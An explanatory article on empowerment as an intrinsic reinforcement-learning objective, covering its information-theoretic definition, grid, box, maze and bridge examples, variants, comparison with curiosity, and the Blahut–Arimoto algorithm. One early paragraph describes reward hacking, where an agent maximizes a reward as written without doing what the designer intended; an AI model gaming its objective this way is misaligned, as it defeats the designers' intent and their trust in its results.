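# Empowerment as an intrinsic objective in reinforcement learning: its definition, its variational bounds, and the behaviour it produces

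## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what it will later perceive. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two outcomes, and can tell them apart, has 1 bit of empowerment. With four such outcomes it has 2 bits, and if its actions make no difference that it can perceive, it has none. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the measure as a general substitute for the goals that designers otherwise write by hand for each new system. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, have since trained agents with empowerment as their only objective.

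### Rewards, and why one might want one without a task

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is whatever learns and makes the choices, and the *environment* is everything else. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes how the two interact. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a number, the *reward*, and a new state. In one of the chapter's examples, an office robot collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or recharge. Its reward is +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

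"More" needs a convention about time. The usual one is to maximize the expected value of a *discounted* sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the agent does slightly better by hurrying. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the whole interaction ends there.

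The agent learns whatever raises this sum, so its behaviour depends heavily on how someone writes the reward. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Murphy discusses such failures as *reward hacking*, in which the agent maximizes the reward as written but does not do what the designer wanted. A correct reward can also be nearly useless if it is zero almost everywhere, because an agent that never reaches the goal has nothing to learn from. Sometimes there is no task yet, as when someone may want a robot that is ready for jobs nobody has specified.

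An *intrinsic reward* is a reward that the agent computes from its own experience, without an external task or score. Murphy sorts these into two families. Knowledge-based rewards, often called artificial curiosity, reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states or finding things it cannot yet predict. Competence-based rewards, which include empowerment, reward it for control, such as reaching goals it has set itself or mastering skills. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the measure, unlike curiosity, was not designed to make an agent explore. It ranks states once the agent knows what its actions do nearby, so it gives an agent in a high-ranking state no reason to explore further, even if the agent knows little about the rest of the world.

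Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced empowerment, began with a problem in biology. Evolution gives feedback mainly through death, they argued, which is too little to tell an animal what to do in every situation, so animals may have a more general signal of which situations are good to be in. One of their models for this signal was a rule of thumb from the board game Othello, which is to prefer positions with more available moves, other things being equal. Counting available actions doesn't work for agents in general because, as they note in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon developed for communication, can account for both.

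### Entropy, mutual information, KL divergence, capacity

A device with two buttons and a lamp is enough to introduce all the quantities. Button A should turn the lamp green and button B should turn it red, but 10% of the time the lamp shows the other colour.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. For N possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely. It then equals log₂ N, so eight equally likely outcomes give 3 bits.

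*Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty about one thing when one learns another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose someone presses each button half the time. The lamp is then green half the time, so the entropy of its colour is 1 bit. Once the button is known, one colour has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between button and lamp is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

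*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. From the 90/10 distribution to an even one, it is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits. In the opposite direction it is 0.74, so it is not an ordinary distance. The figure 0.53 appears again because mutual information is an average of KL divergences. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) write it this way in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, taking the divergence from the outcomes each input produces to the outcomes overall, then averaging over inputs. Here each button changes the lamp's distribution from even to 90/10, which gives 0.53 bits per button and an average of 0.53. A choice carries information to the extent that it shifts the outcome from what one would expect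 without knowing the choice.

All of this took for granted that the person presses both buttons equally often. If they press A 90% of the time, the lamp is green 82% of the time, its entropy falls to 0.68 bits, and the mutual information falls to 0.21. If they only ever press A, it is zero, although the device has not changed. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence on habit by taking the best case:

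C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Capacity is the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing the input. For this device, pressing each button equally often achieves the maximum, which is 0.53 bits. Unlike mutual information, capacity depends only on the channel, not on how someone uses it.

### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's idea was to treat the agent as both sender and receiver, with the world as the wire between them. The agent transmits by acting and receives by sensing. Its empowerment in state s is the capacity of that channel:

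E(s) = max over p(a) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s)

Here s is the agent's starting state at time t, Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, one per time step, and a is a particular sequence. The number n is called the horizon. Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's sensor reading at the end of the sequence. The environment enters only through p(sₜ₊ₙ | a, s), the probability of each reading given the action sequence and starting state. Finally, p(a) is a probability distribution over whole sequences. Empowerment uses the distribution that maximizes the mutual information between the action sequence and the final reading, regardless of how the agent actually chooses its actions.

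The first version of the formula, in 2005, left the start state implicit. It is explicit in Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, and in Salge and colleagues. Making it explicit can change the result. Suppose a coin toss decides whether "up" on a light switch means on or off. If the state specifies the wiring, the switch gives its user full control of the light, which is 1 bit. If the state doesn't specify the wiring, the light is equally likely to be on or off whichever way the user flips the switch, so the capacity is zero. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 primer, still uses the 2005 formula in both forms, and notes that an agent needs the form that distinguishes between states to act on empowerment.

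The definition of empowerment requires the actions to be chosen independently of anything else that is going on. If a man opens his umbrella whenever clouds gather, there is plenty of mutual information between the umbrella and the rain that follows, even though he does not control the weather. The definition avoids mistaking this for control by drawing the actions from an independent source of randomness, so any mutual information between them and a later sensor reading must come from their effect on the world.

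The other is that E(s) measures what the agent could do from s, regardless of what it actually does. An agent that stands still at a crossroads has all the empowerment the crossroads offers. Definitions vary, however. Murphy, for example, defines empowerment as plain mutual information, without the maximum, while Ji and colleagues distinguish the two as potential and effective empowerment.

To use empowerment as a reward, one gives the agent E(s) in each state s and trains a policy to maximize the discounted sum. This gives the agent an incentive to reach states where it would have the most control, but not to exercise that control.

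### Counting outcomes

In a world without chance, the formula collapses into a count. Salge and colleagues give the argument in three steps. If every action sequence has exactly one result, then knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so H(S|A) = 0 and the mutual information is simply H(S), the entropy of the final reading. That entropy is highest when all reachable readings are equally likely. And the agent can always make them equally likely, by picking one sequence for each reachable reading and choosing evenly among those. So

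E(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes within reach)

An agent with two actions that reliably lead to two different outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Adding a third action that duplicates one of the others does not change this. Choosing uniformly among the three actions would produce one outcome twice as often as the other and transmit only 0.92 bits, but empowerment is the maximum over p(a), which is still 1 bit and is reached when the two outcomes are equally likely. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

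The standard illustration is an endless square grid. The agent can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach every cell at most n steps away: its own cell, 4 cells at distance one, 8 at distance two, and so on up to 4n at distance n. The total is 2n² + 2n + 1, and the n-step empowerment is

log₂ (2n² + 2n + 1)

Empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits over one step, log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits over two, and log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits over five. It is the same wherever the agent stands and grows slowly with the horizon n. Once n is large, doubling it adds about 2 bits.

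The 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences of length five lead to only 61 places, and choosing among the sequences at random would not spread the agent evenly over those places. At two steps, 5 of the 25 sequences end where they began, while only one leads to each of the four farthest cells. The mutual information under random choice is therefore 3.54 bits, below the capacity of 3.70 bits.

When outcomes are partly random, counting the reachable ones can overstate empowerment. If each of two actions has its outcome flipped 10% of the time, both outcomes remain reachable, but the capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, as in the two-button device. Or consider a ring of four positions with four actions, each of which lands the agent on its target or on the next position clockwise with equal probability. All four positions are reachable, which would give 2 bits without noise, but each action leaves 1 bit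 of uncertainty about the outcome, so the capacity is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The agent can achieve this by choosing between two opposite targets, whose outcomes never overlap. Under noise, empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can bring about *reliably*. The best p(a) is then seldom obvious, and finding it generally requires an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a dead agent, such as one eaten by a predator, as an agent whose actions all have the same effect. Its empowerment is then exactly 0. The prospect of death also lowers empowerment beforehand, because every action sequence that ends in death leads to the same reading. If an agent could reach four places but two of them are fatal, it has three distinguishable outcomes, two alive and one dead, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits instead of 2. The reward doesn't need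 a term for avoiding the predator, but the modeller must accurately describe how the predator affects the agent's options.

### The box

The best-known example in the 2005 paper places a single one-cell box on the endless grid and uses a horizon of five steps. Klyubin and colleagues varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position as well as the agent's. They then computed empowerment for every starting cell. More than five cells from the box, empowerment is always 5.93 bits. Closer to the box, it followed three different patterns.

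| 5-step empowerment, in bits | Agent perceives the box | Agent does not perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box stays fixed | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 to 7.79 | 5.93 everywhere |

An agent that tries to walk into a fixed box stays where it is, so the box puts some cells out of reach and slightly lowers empowerment nearby. The lowest value is 5.86 bits, or log₂ 58, compared with log₂ 61 on the open grid. It occurs when the box is right beside the agent. The three lost cells are the box's own and the two farthest ones in the straight line behind it, which are out of reach because going around the box adds two steps.

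Adding a pushable box can raise the agent's empowerment. The agent can still reach the same 61 cells in five steps, but it can now arrive in the same cell with the box in different places, and each combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate outcome. Suppose the box is directly to the agent's right and the horizon is two steps. Going right and then up pushes the box one cell, whereas going up and then right ends in the same cell without moving the box. Going right and then left returns the agent to its starting cell with the box displaced. The 13 reachable cells become 16 combinations, and empowerment rises from 3.70 bits to 4. Over five steps, it rises as high as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable outcomes. On the empty grid, an agent would need a horizon of ten steps to match that.

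If the sensor doesn't report the box's position, empowerment around the fixed box stays the same. That box never moves, so its position gives no information about the agent's actions, and it still limits where the agent can go. The pushable box, however, no longer has any effect on empowerment. It gives way whenever the agent walks into it, so it never alters the agent's position, which is all the sensor reports. Empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as if there were no box.

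Salge and colleagues stress that the agent that cannot perceive the box moves it just as much as the agent that can. Because the same actions lead to the same states, an outside observer would say that both agents can change the world equally, but their empowerment differs by nearly 2 bits.

### Sensors, actions and horizon

Empowerment depends on both the agent and its environment. Its value varies with the environment's dynamics, what the agent can sense, what it can do, and how far ahead one looks.

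Klyubin and colleagues deliberately made empowerment depend on what the agent can sense. In their companion paper, they ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The answer depends on whether the feel of the moving hand counts or only which page ends up open. There seemed to be no neutral way to decide, so they took the agent's perspective, from which two actions differ only if the agent can perceive a difference. In this sense, a person has no control over a particular neuron in their own brain, even if a neurosurgeon can watch them make it fire on request. Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether an ability is useful. An animal that lives in total darkness gains no empowerment from its eyes alone. If it could also produce a flash, the eyes and flash together would add to its empowerment, whether or not flashing did it any good.

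The definition also leaves open which readings to count. The standard formula uses only the reading at the end of the sequence, but the same paper allows other choices, such as all the readings along the way or the agent's memory. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could compute empowerment from a location sensor alone.

The set of actions matters in the same way, and even seemingly trivial details can have an effect. If an agent on the open grid must move at every step, then after five steps it can only be on cells an odd number of steps from where it started. This reduces its possible outcomes from 61 to 36, and its empowerment to 5.17 bits.

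The horizon decides how much of the world enters the calculation at all. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment throughout a maze of 10 by 10 cells at four horizons:

| Horizon | Lowest value in the maze (bits) | Highest value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 | 3.70 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 | 5.52 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 | 6.41 |

With a horizon of one step, empowerment depends only on the walls around the agent's own cell. A dead end has an empowerment of 1 bit, because the agent can only stay or leave the way it came, and a cell with no walls has log₂ 5 bits. An agent in a small closed room whose walls are just out of reach therefore has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. At five steps, the agent can reach 46 cells from the best cell and 11 from the worst, so empowerment begins to reflect the layout of the maze. Nothing beyond the horizon affects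 the value. On the box grid, an agent six cells from the box has the same empowerment as an agent a thousand cells away. Klyubin and colleagues explain in their 2008 paper that empowerment grows only logarithmically with the horizon over uniform ground, but jumps when the horizon first includes something the agent can manipulate.

Lengthening the horizon can make empowerment less useful for telling cells apart. In the maze, the gap between the best and the worst cell grows from 1.32 bits at one step to 2.12 at two, then narrows to 2.06 at five and 1.91 at ten. Once the horizon is long enough for the agent to get from any cell to any other, every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and empowerment gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another. Too rich a sensor has the same effect. If the agent's readings record every action it has taken, all 3,125 five-step sequences become distinguishable,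 and every cell scores 11.61 bits regardless of the walls. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after deities who could see and do everything, and so had to enter human affairs in more limited form to find anything worth doing. The agent's sensing and reach must be limited for empowerment to rank states, and in 2013 Salge and colleagues still considered the choice of those limits an open research question.

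## Control an agent could have and control it exercises

The definition of empowerment assigns one number to each state. Researchers also use the word for several related quantities, and agents can behave quite differently depending on which one they are trained on.

### Climbing the hill and walking down it

Ji and colleagues use the example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, with trails leading down from the top in different directions. A hiker who climbs to the top and stays there has many options but uses none of them. Walking down a trail uses the options but also gives them up, since few places are easy to reach from the foot of the hill.

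Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, separated these two things. He called empowerment a *potential* quantity, as opposed to the *actual* information flow, which is what the agent transmits by behaving as it does. Ji and colleagues turn this into a pair of definitions. They start from *skills*, which are policies selected by a label z, such as "take the north trail". The agent draws a label at random, follows the policy for that label, and some time later is in a state S₊. The *effective empowerment* of a set of skills π, starting from s, is the mutual information between the label and the later state:

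E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s)

*Potential empowerment* is the most that any set of skills could achieve from the same starting state:

E_pot(s) = max over π of E_eff(π, s)

Suppose seven separate trails lead down from the summit and S₊ is the hiker's position at nightfall. Counting staying put, there are eight possible outcomes. A set of skills that reaches all eight equally often has an effective empowerment of 3 bits. A set that reaches only four, equally often, has 2 bits, and a set in which every skill keeps the hiker at the summit has 0. The summit's potential empowerment is 3 bits in all three cases, because it depends on the place and not on which set of skills the hiker uses there.

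These definitions differ from the 2005 formula in two technical ways. First, all labels are equally likely, which loses no generality because a set of skills can give a favoured behaviour more than one label. Second, S₊ has no fixed horizon. Ji and colleagues use a random stopping time, with probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step, so the discount factor determines how far ahead they measure.

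An agent rewarded with E_pot(s) learns to move towards states with higher empowerment. Capdepuy expected it to stop when it reached a good state and return there if noise pushed it away. Training for effective empowerment instead produces a collection of skills that take the agent away from its starting point in different directions. Most large-scale work has trained skills of this sort. Ji and colleagues complain that recent papers do not always specify which of the two quantities they mean.

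### The actions that measure and the actions that move

Even potential empowerment alone involves two sets of actions. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) call the first set *probing* actions. These are used only to calculate a state's score, and the agent never carries them out. The agent usually acts much more simply, by taking whichever action leads to the neighbouring state with the highest score.

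A three-cell corridor in Capdepuy's thesis shows the difference between the control an agent could have and the control it exercises. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It has three possible outcomes from the middle cell, or 1.58 bits of empowerment, and two from either end, or 1 bit. To reach 1.58 bits, the source distribution must give each action a probability of one third. An agent that chose its actions this way would leave the middle cell two times out of three. The policy that maximizes empowerment instead moves to the middle cell and stays there, so its actions then transmit no information.

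The same caution applies when a robot computes the empowerment of a person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) stresses that the maximizing behaviour is used to score the state, not to predict what the person will do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate term, "on-policy empowerment", for the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows, which is zero for the agent standing in the middle of the corridor.

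An agent can probe its control by executing skills in the environment, not only by imagining them. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent spend the first part of each training episode moving to high-scoring states and the second part executing a randomly drawn skill from wherever it has arrived. The skills determine the states' scores, but a separate policy moves the agent toward the high-scoring ones.

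In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) regard the separation between the control an agent could have and the control it exercises as a practical defect. They work on model predictive control, in which a controller simulates many candidate plans, improves the best ones, carries out the first action and then plans again. The standard empowerment controller for continuous systems is poorly suited to this method. It estimates the effect of small random pushes around a plan of doing nothing, then moves in the direction that raises the estimate, which requires second derivatives of the system's dynamics. Chung and colleagues instead apply the pushes around each plan the controller considers, and choose the plan for which the pushes would spread the final states most widely. In simulation, a one-legged hopper that had fallen to the ground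 got up and held a crouch indefinitely, without any reward for standing. Under the standard controller, its empowerment fluctuated and fell to a low value.

The paper describes this as a single distribution for probing and acting, but it only partly combines the two. The hopper carries out the plan at the centre of the distribution. It still never carries out the variations around that plan, which are used to measure its control.

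### Fixed plans and reacting policies

The probing actions in the 2005 definition are *open-loop*, meaning the agent chooses a whole sequence in advance and carries it out regardless of what happens. *Closed-loop* choices are policies that respond to events along the way. The two give the same empowerment in a deterministic environment, because the agent could have worked out beforehand anything it learns along the way. In a stochastic one, they can rank states in opposite orders.

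*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) demonstrates this with a "dangerous" grid world. A narrow corridor at the top left leads to a large open square, whose cells alternate between two colours like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. Any other action, including standing still, sends the agent to a trap in the top left corner, from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe actions also sometimes fail, leaving the agent where it was.

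The last rule ruins a fixed plan. Suppose safe moves succeed 80% of the time, and the agent starts well inside the square on a left–right cell. It can choose a first action that is certain to be safe. After that, it is on an up–down cell with probability 0.8 and still on the original cell with probability 0.2. An agent that can see checks the colour before acting again. An agent with a fixed plan has already chosen its second action, and even the best choice, up or down, lands it in the trap 20% of the time. It has to guess again at every later step, so its chance of avoiding the trap for n steps is at most 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which is 33% for six steps and 9% for twelve. Once it is in the trap, its sensor reading gives almost no clue to which sequence it chose.

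Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for horizons of one to six steps. In the square, it was low and fell as the action sequences got longer. It was highest in the corridor, so an agent maximizing open-loop empowerment would stay there and avoid the square, where it could do the most. With policies that react to observations, an agent can cross the square safely, and the number of places it can choose between grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps. The agents they trained with such policies learned to travel to different parts of the square.

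The paper concedes that this world looks contrived but argues that the situation is common. People walk and drive around cities quite safely, but would almost certainly have an accident if they fixed every movement in advance. A measure based on fixed action sequences would therefore give a pedestrian on a busy street very little control.

The traps aren't essential either. In a second experiment, Gregor and colleagues used ordinary grids in which the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. They trained one agent to react and another that received only the starting and final states, then converted each agent's empowerment into an approximate number of places it could reliably reach:

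| Grid | Steps | Fixed sequences | Reacting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, the two values are 2.2 and 5.5 bits. Trained networks achieved these values, which are not exact capacities, so some of the gap could come from how well each network learned. The open-loop calculation in the dangerous grid is exact, so it doesn't have that problem. Gregor and colleagues conclude that one should not use open-loop policies even to measure empowerment.

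### Directed information

If an agent's actions can respond to events, the mutual information between its actions and observations can come from reaction as well as control, as with the man with the umbrella, who reacts to the weather without controlling it. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin land and then presses a button marked heads or tails to match, but the buttons aren't connected to anything. Over the whole episode, its actions and observations share 1 bit of mutual information, even though it controls nothing.

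One remedy is the one that Gregor and colleagues and Ji and colleagues use. They draw a label before anything happens and measure how much the outcome reveals about that label. The label cannot depend on the coin, so the useless buttons score 0. The other remedy is to compare each observation only with the actions that came before it:

I(A → O) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

This quantity is *directed information*, which Massey introduced in 1990 for communication channels with feedback. Aₜ is the action at step t and Oₜ is the observation that follows it. Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the newest observation beyond what the earlier observations revealed. The total is 0 in the coin example because the coin lands before the agent presses a button, and nothing the agent sees afterwards depends on the press. The missing bit flows from observation to action.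 *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses this reverse flow to define an agent's plasticity, which equals the environment's empowerment over the agent.

Capdepuy proposed measuring closed-loop capacity as the largest directed information that any reacting policy can achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this form and explain that it is never lower than the open-loop value, because the maximization includes fixed action sequences, for which directed information equals ordinary mutual information. They also show that the directed information limits how much information the outcome can contain about anything chosen beforehand (in their case, a person's goal), because the choice can affect the world only through the actions.

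Their version counts every state along the way, not just the last one, which can change the result considerably. On the endless grid, counting whole paths instead of end points raises five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to 11.61 bits, even though the grid is deterministic, so reacting to intermediate states makes no difference. Comparing open-loop and closed-loop values is therefore informative only if both count the same outcomes.

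### Process empowerment and the windy bridge

*Process empowerment*, which Tiomkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, also lets the probing policies react, but it is not directed information. It is the largest mutual information between the final observation and everything that happened on the way there:

E_PR(s) = max over reacting policies of I(S_final; S_between, A | s)

Here A stands for all the actions and S_between for all the observations between the start and the end. Tiomkin and colleagues can compute this form exactly in small worlds, using a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that updates the policy for each time step in turn. Its drawback is that S_between includes things the agent didn't cause. If a coin lands at the first step and remains in view until the last, the early observation predicts the final one perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit even for an agent that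 controls nothing. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that noise contributes to their measure and describe a stricter version that would count only the effect of the actions, but they do not yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

The main example is a bridge, three cells long, between a cramped area on the left and open ground on the right. Water lies on both sides, and an agent that falls in can no longer affect anything. Wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment falls as the agent steps onto the bridge, because most fixed action sequences that start there end in the water, and it recovers only past the middle. An agent that always moves to a cell with higher open-loop empowerment therefore never crosses. Process empowerment rises all the way across, because a policy that corrects for the wind can reach the open ground. The two measures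 are identical without wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

Some of that gap may come from wind rather than control, because process empowerment counts both, and the comparison doesn't separate them. The direction of the result is still believable, because the label-based measure of Gregor and colleagues excludes noise and shows the same pattern.

Tiomkin and colleagues also tried using the measure to correct a crude plan. In a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, the plan was always to go right, which led the agent into the horseshoe. Mixing in actions that raised empowerment guided the agent around it. When random disturbances occurred at 20% of steps, open-loop empowerment stopped helping, but process empowerment still worked with the same three-step horizon.

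### A screen, a remote control and an empty room

Empowerment is easy to confuse with curiosity because both give an agent something to do without a task. Three example rooms, each considered separately with a horizon of one step, illustrate the difference. In the first, a screen shows one of 16 images at each step, chosen at random. The second has the same screen and a remote control with 16 buttons, each of which brings up a particular image. The third is empty.

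The random screen has 4 bits of entropy whatever the agent does, so empowerment is 4 − 4 = 0. The empty room also scores 0, because nothing there can vary. With the remote, the image has 4 bits of entropy when the agent presses buttons at random, and none once the button is known, so empowerment is 4 − 0 = 4 bits. An agent maximizing empowerment goes to the room with the remote and is indifferent between the other two. Once there, it has no reason to keep changing channels unless it is rewarded for effective empowerment.

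Different forms of curiosity favour different rooms. The simplest rewards the agent for its errors in predicting the next observation. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that when events are random, even an agent with a perfect model expects a reward equal to their entropy. The random screen therefore gives a reward of 4 bits per step indefinitely, while the remote gives a reward only until the agent has learned what each button does. As a result, this agent ends up in front of the random screen, a failure researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

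A *novelty* reward is high for observations that the agent has rarely seen. Both screens attract such an agent at first, but the reward fades as the images become familiar. The agent can see all 16 images in 16 presses of the remote, while the random screen takes about 54 steps on average to show them all.

*Information gain* rewards the agent for improving its model of the world. This reward fades at the random screen once the agent has a good estimate of how often each image appears, even though the agent will never predict the next image. It fades with the remote once the agent knows what the buttons do.

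| Reward | Random screen | Screen with remote | Empty room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 | 4 bits, permanently | 0 |
| Prediction error | 4 bits, permanently | Fades once the buttons are known | 0 once known |
| Novelty | Fades as the images become familiar | Fades, and can do so sooner | Fades almost at once |
| Information gain | Fades once the frequencies are known | Fades once the buttons are known | Fades almost at once |

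Novelty fades here only because there are just 16 images. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a reward that doesn't draw an agent to a screen flipping among a few preset images could still keep it forever in front of a screen that always shows new ones. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested a similar case, in which an agent moving through a maze could look at a screen of fresh white noise at any time. One of the rewards tested was random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate a fixed, random network and rewards the agent where the imitation is poor, as it tends to be for unfamiliar sights. This reward was highest when the agent looked at the noise.

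Because of the noisy-TV problem, an agent can learn almost nothing, even about the predictable parts of its environment. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) used a grid of 900 cells, 450 of which always looked the same, while noisy cells showed a new random pattern of 200 pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent with the earlier of two classic curiosity rewards from 1991 had a prediction error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, about the same as the unavoidable error on pure noise (7.07). The error was 2.35 for an agent that moved at random and 2.94 for one with the later reward.

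According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), one early fix was to reward only prediction errors that shrink over time. Another was to predict only the features of the world that the agent can affect. This seems closer to empowerment, but it fails if the remote switches to a random channel, because the agent affects the screen and still can't predict the result. Empowerment measures how much control the agent has. If the agent can either keep the current image or replace it with a random one of the 16, it controls whether the image changes but not what it changes to. The capacity is then 0.83 bits, compared with 4 bits for the working remote.

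Gregor and colleagues tested an agent in an environment that mixed control with noise. The agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, but the environment chose the handwriting at random from a collection of 60,000 images. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, but the agent could choose only among 100 pairs of digits. It learned to distinguish 99.5 outcomes, which covers nearly all the digit pairs and none of the variation in handwriting. In another test, they added two objects that moved at random in the agent's view, and its empowerment stayed the same.

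Empowerment's treatment of noise contrasts most sharply with that of the *maximum occupancy* principle, which *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) discusses alongside it. Both favour agents with many possible futures, but maximum occupancy can include a bonus for the entropy of the next state given the action, a term that empowerment subtracts. With this bonus, a screen showing random images attracts the agent indefinitely.

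Empowerment does not replace curiosity, because an agent that has never used the remote doesn't know that the room gives it 4 bits of empowerment. Gregor and colleagues argue that options are of no use to an agent that cannot learn to exercise them, so it should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control *after* learning. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combines empowerment with information gain because computing empowerment requires a model of what actions do, and information gain improves that model. People playing an open-world game seem to shift from gaining information to gaining empowerment. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), the information players gained per episode fell as they used up the easily accessible observations, while their empowerment kept rising steadily.

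## The variational lower bound, step by step

An agent that uses empowerment as its reward needs an empowerment value for every state it visits. The definition gives no direct way to compute this value because it requires a maximum over every possible distribution of action sequences. For small worlds with known rules, an algorithm from 1972 finds that maximum to any precision. For larger worlds, researchers usually train a network to infer the agent's actions from the state it reached, then use the quality of those inferences to estimate empowerment.

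### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Here s is the starting state, a is a whole action sequence and s′ is the final state. The source distribution ω(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each sequence, and the environment's dynamics p(s′|a,s) give the probability that the sequence leads from s to s′. Together they determine the *posterior* p(a|s′,s), which is the probability that the agent chose a, given that it started in s and ended in s′.

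The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works on two distributions in turn, the source ω and a table q that holds the posterior. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, write its updates as

q(a|s′,s) = p(s′|a,s) ω(a|s) / Σ_b p(s′|b,s) ω(b|s)

ω(a|s) = exp( Σ_s′ p(s′|a,s) ln q(a|s′,s) ) / Z(s)

The sum over b runs over all action sequences, and Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update for q is Bayes' rule. The update for ω moves probability towards sequences that can be identified well from the final state.

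Suppose a lamp has two buttons. Button A always turns it green, while button B turns it red half the time and green otherwise. If both are pressed equally often at first, a red lamp means B was pressed, and a green lamp means A was pressed with probability 2/3. The update for ω gives A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of √(1/3 × 1) = 0.577, which normalize to 0.536 and 0.464. Another round raises A to 0.559, and the values settle at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Mutual information rises from 0.311 bits to the capacity, 0.322 bits. Leibfried and colleagues cite the general result that the procedure converges to the maximum from any start that gives every sequence some probability, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds.

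If every action sequence has a deterministic outcome, one round is enough. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. Choosing evenly among them transmits only 0.08 bits. After one round, the odd action has probability 1/2, the other 99 share the rest, and the agent transmits 1 bit. They also show that skipping the maximization makes a bigger difference over longer horizons. In a three-state world, they convert mutual information into an effective number of outcomes. From one state, the best distribution over action sequences achieves 2 at every horizon. Under random choice, the number falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because most five-step sequences lead to a state the agent cannot leave.

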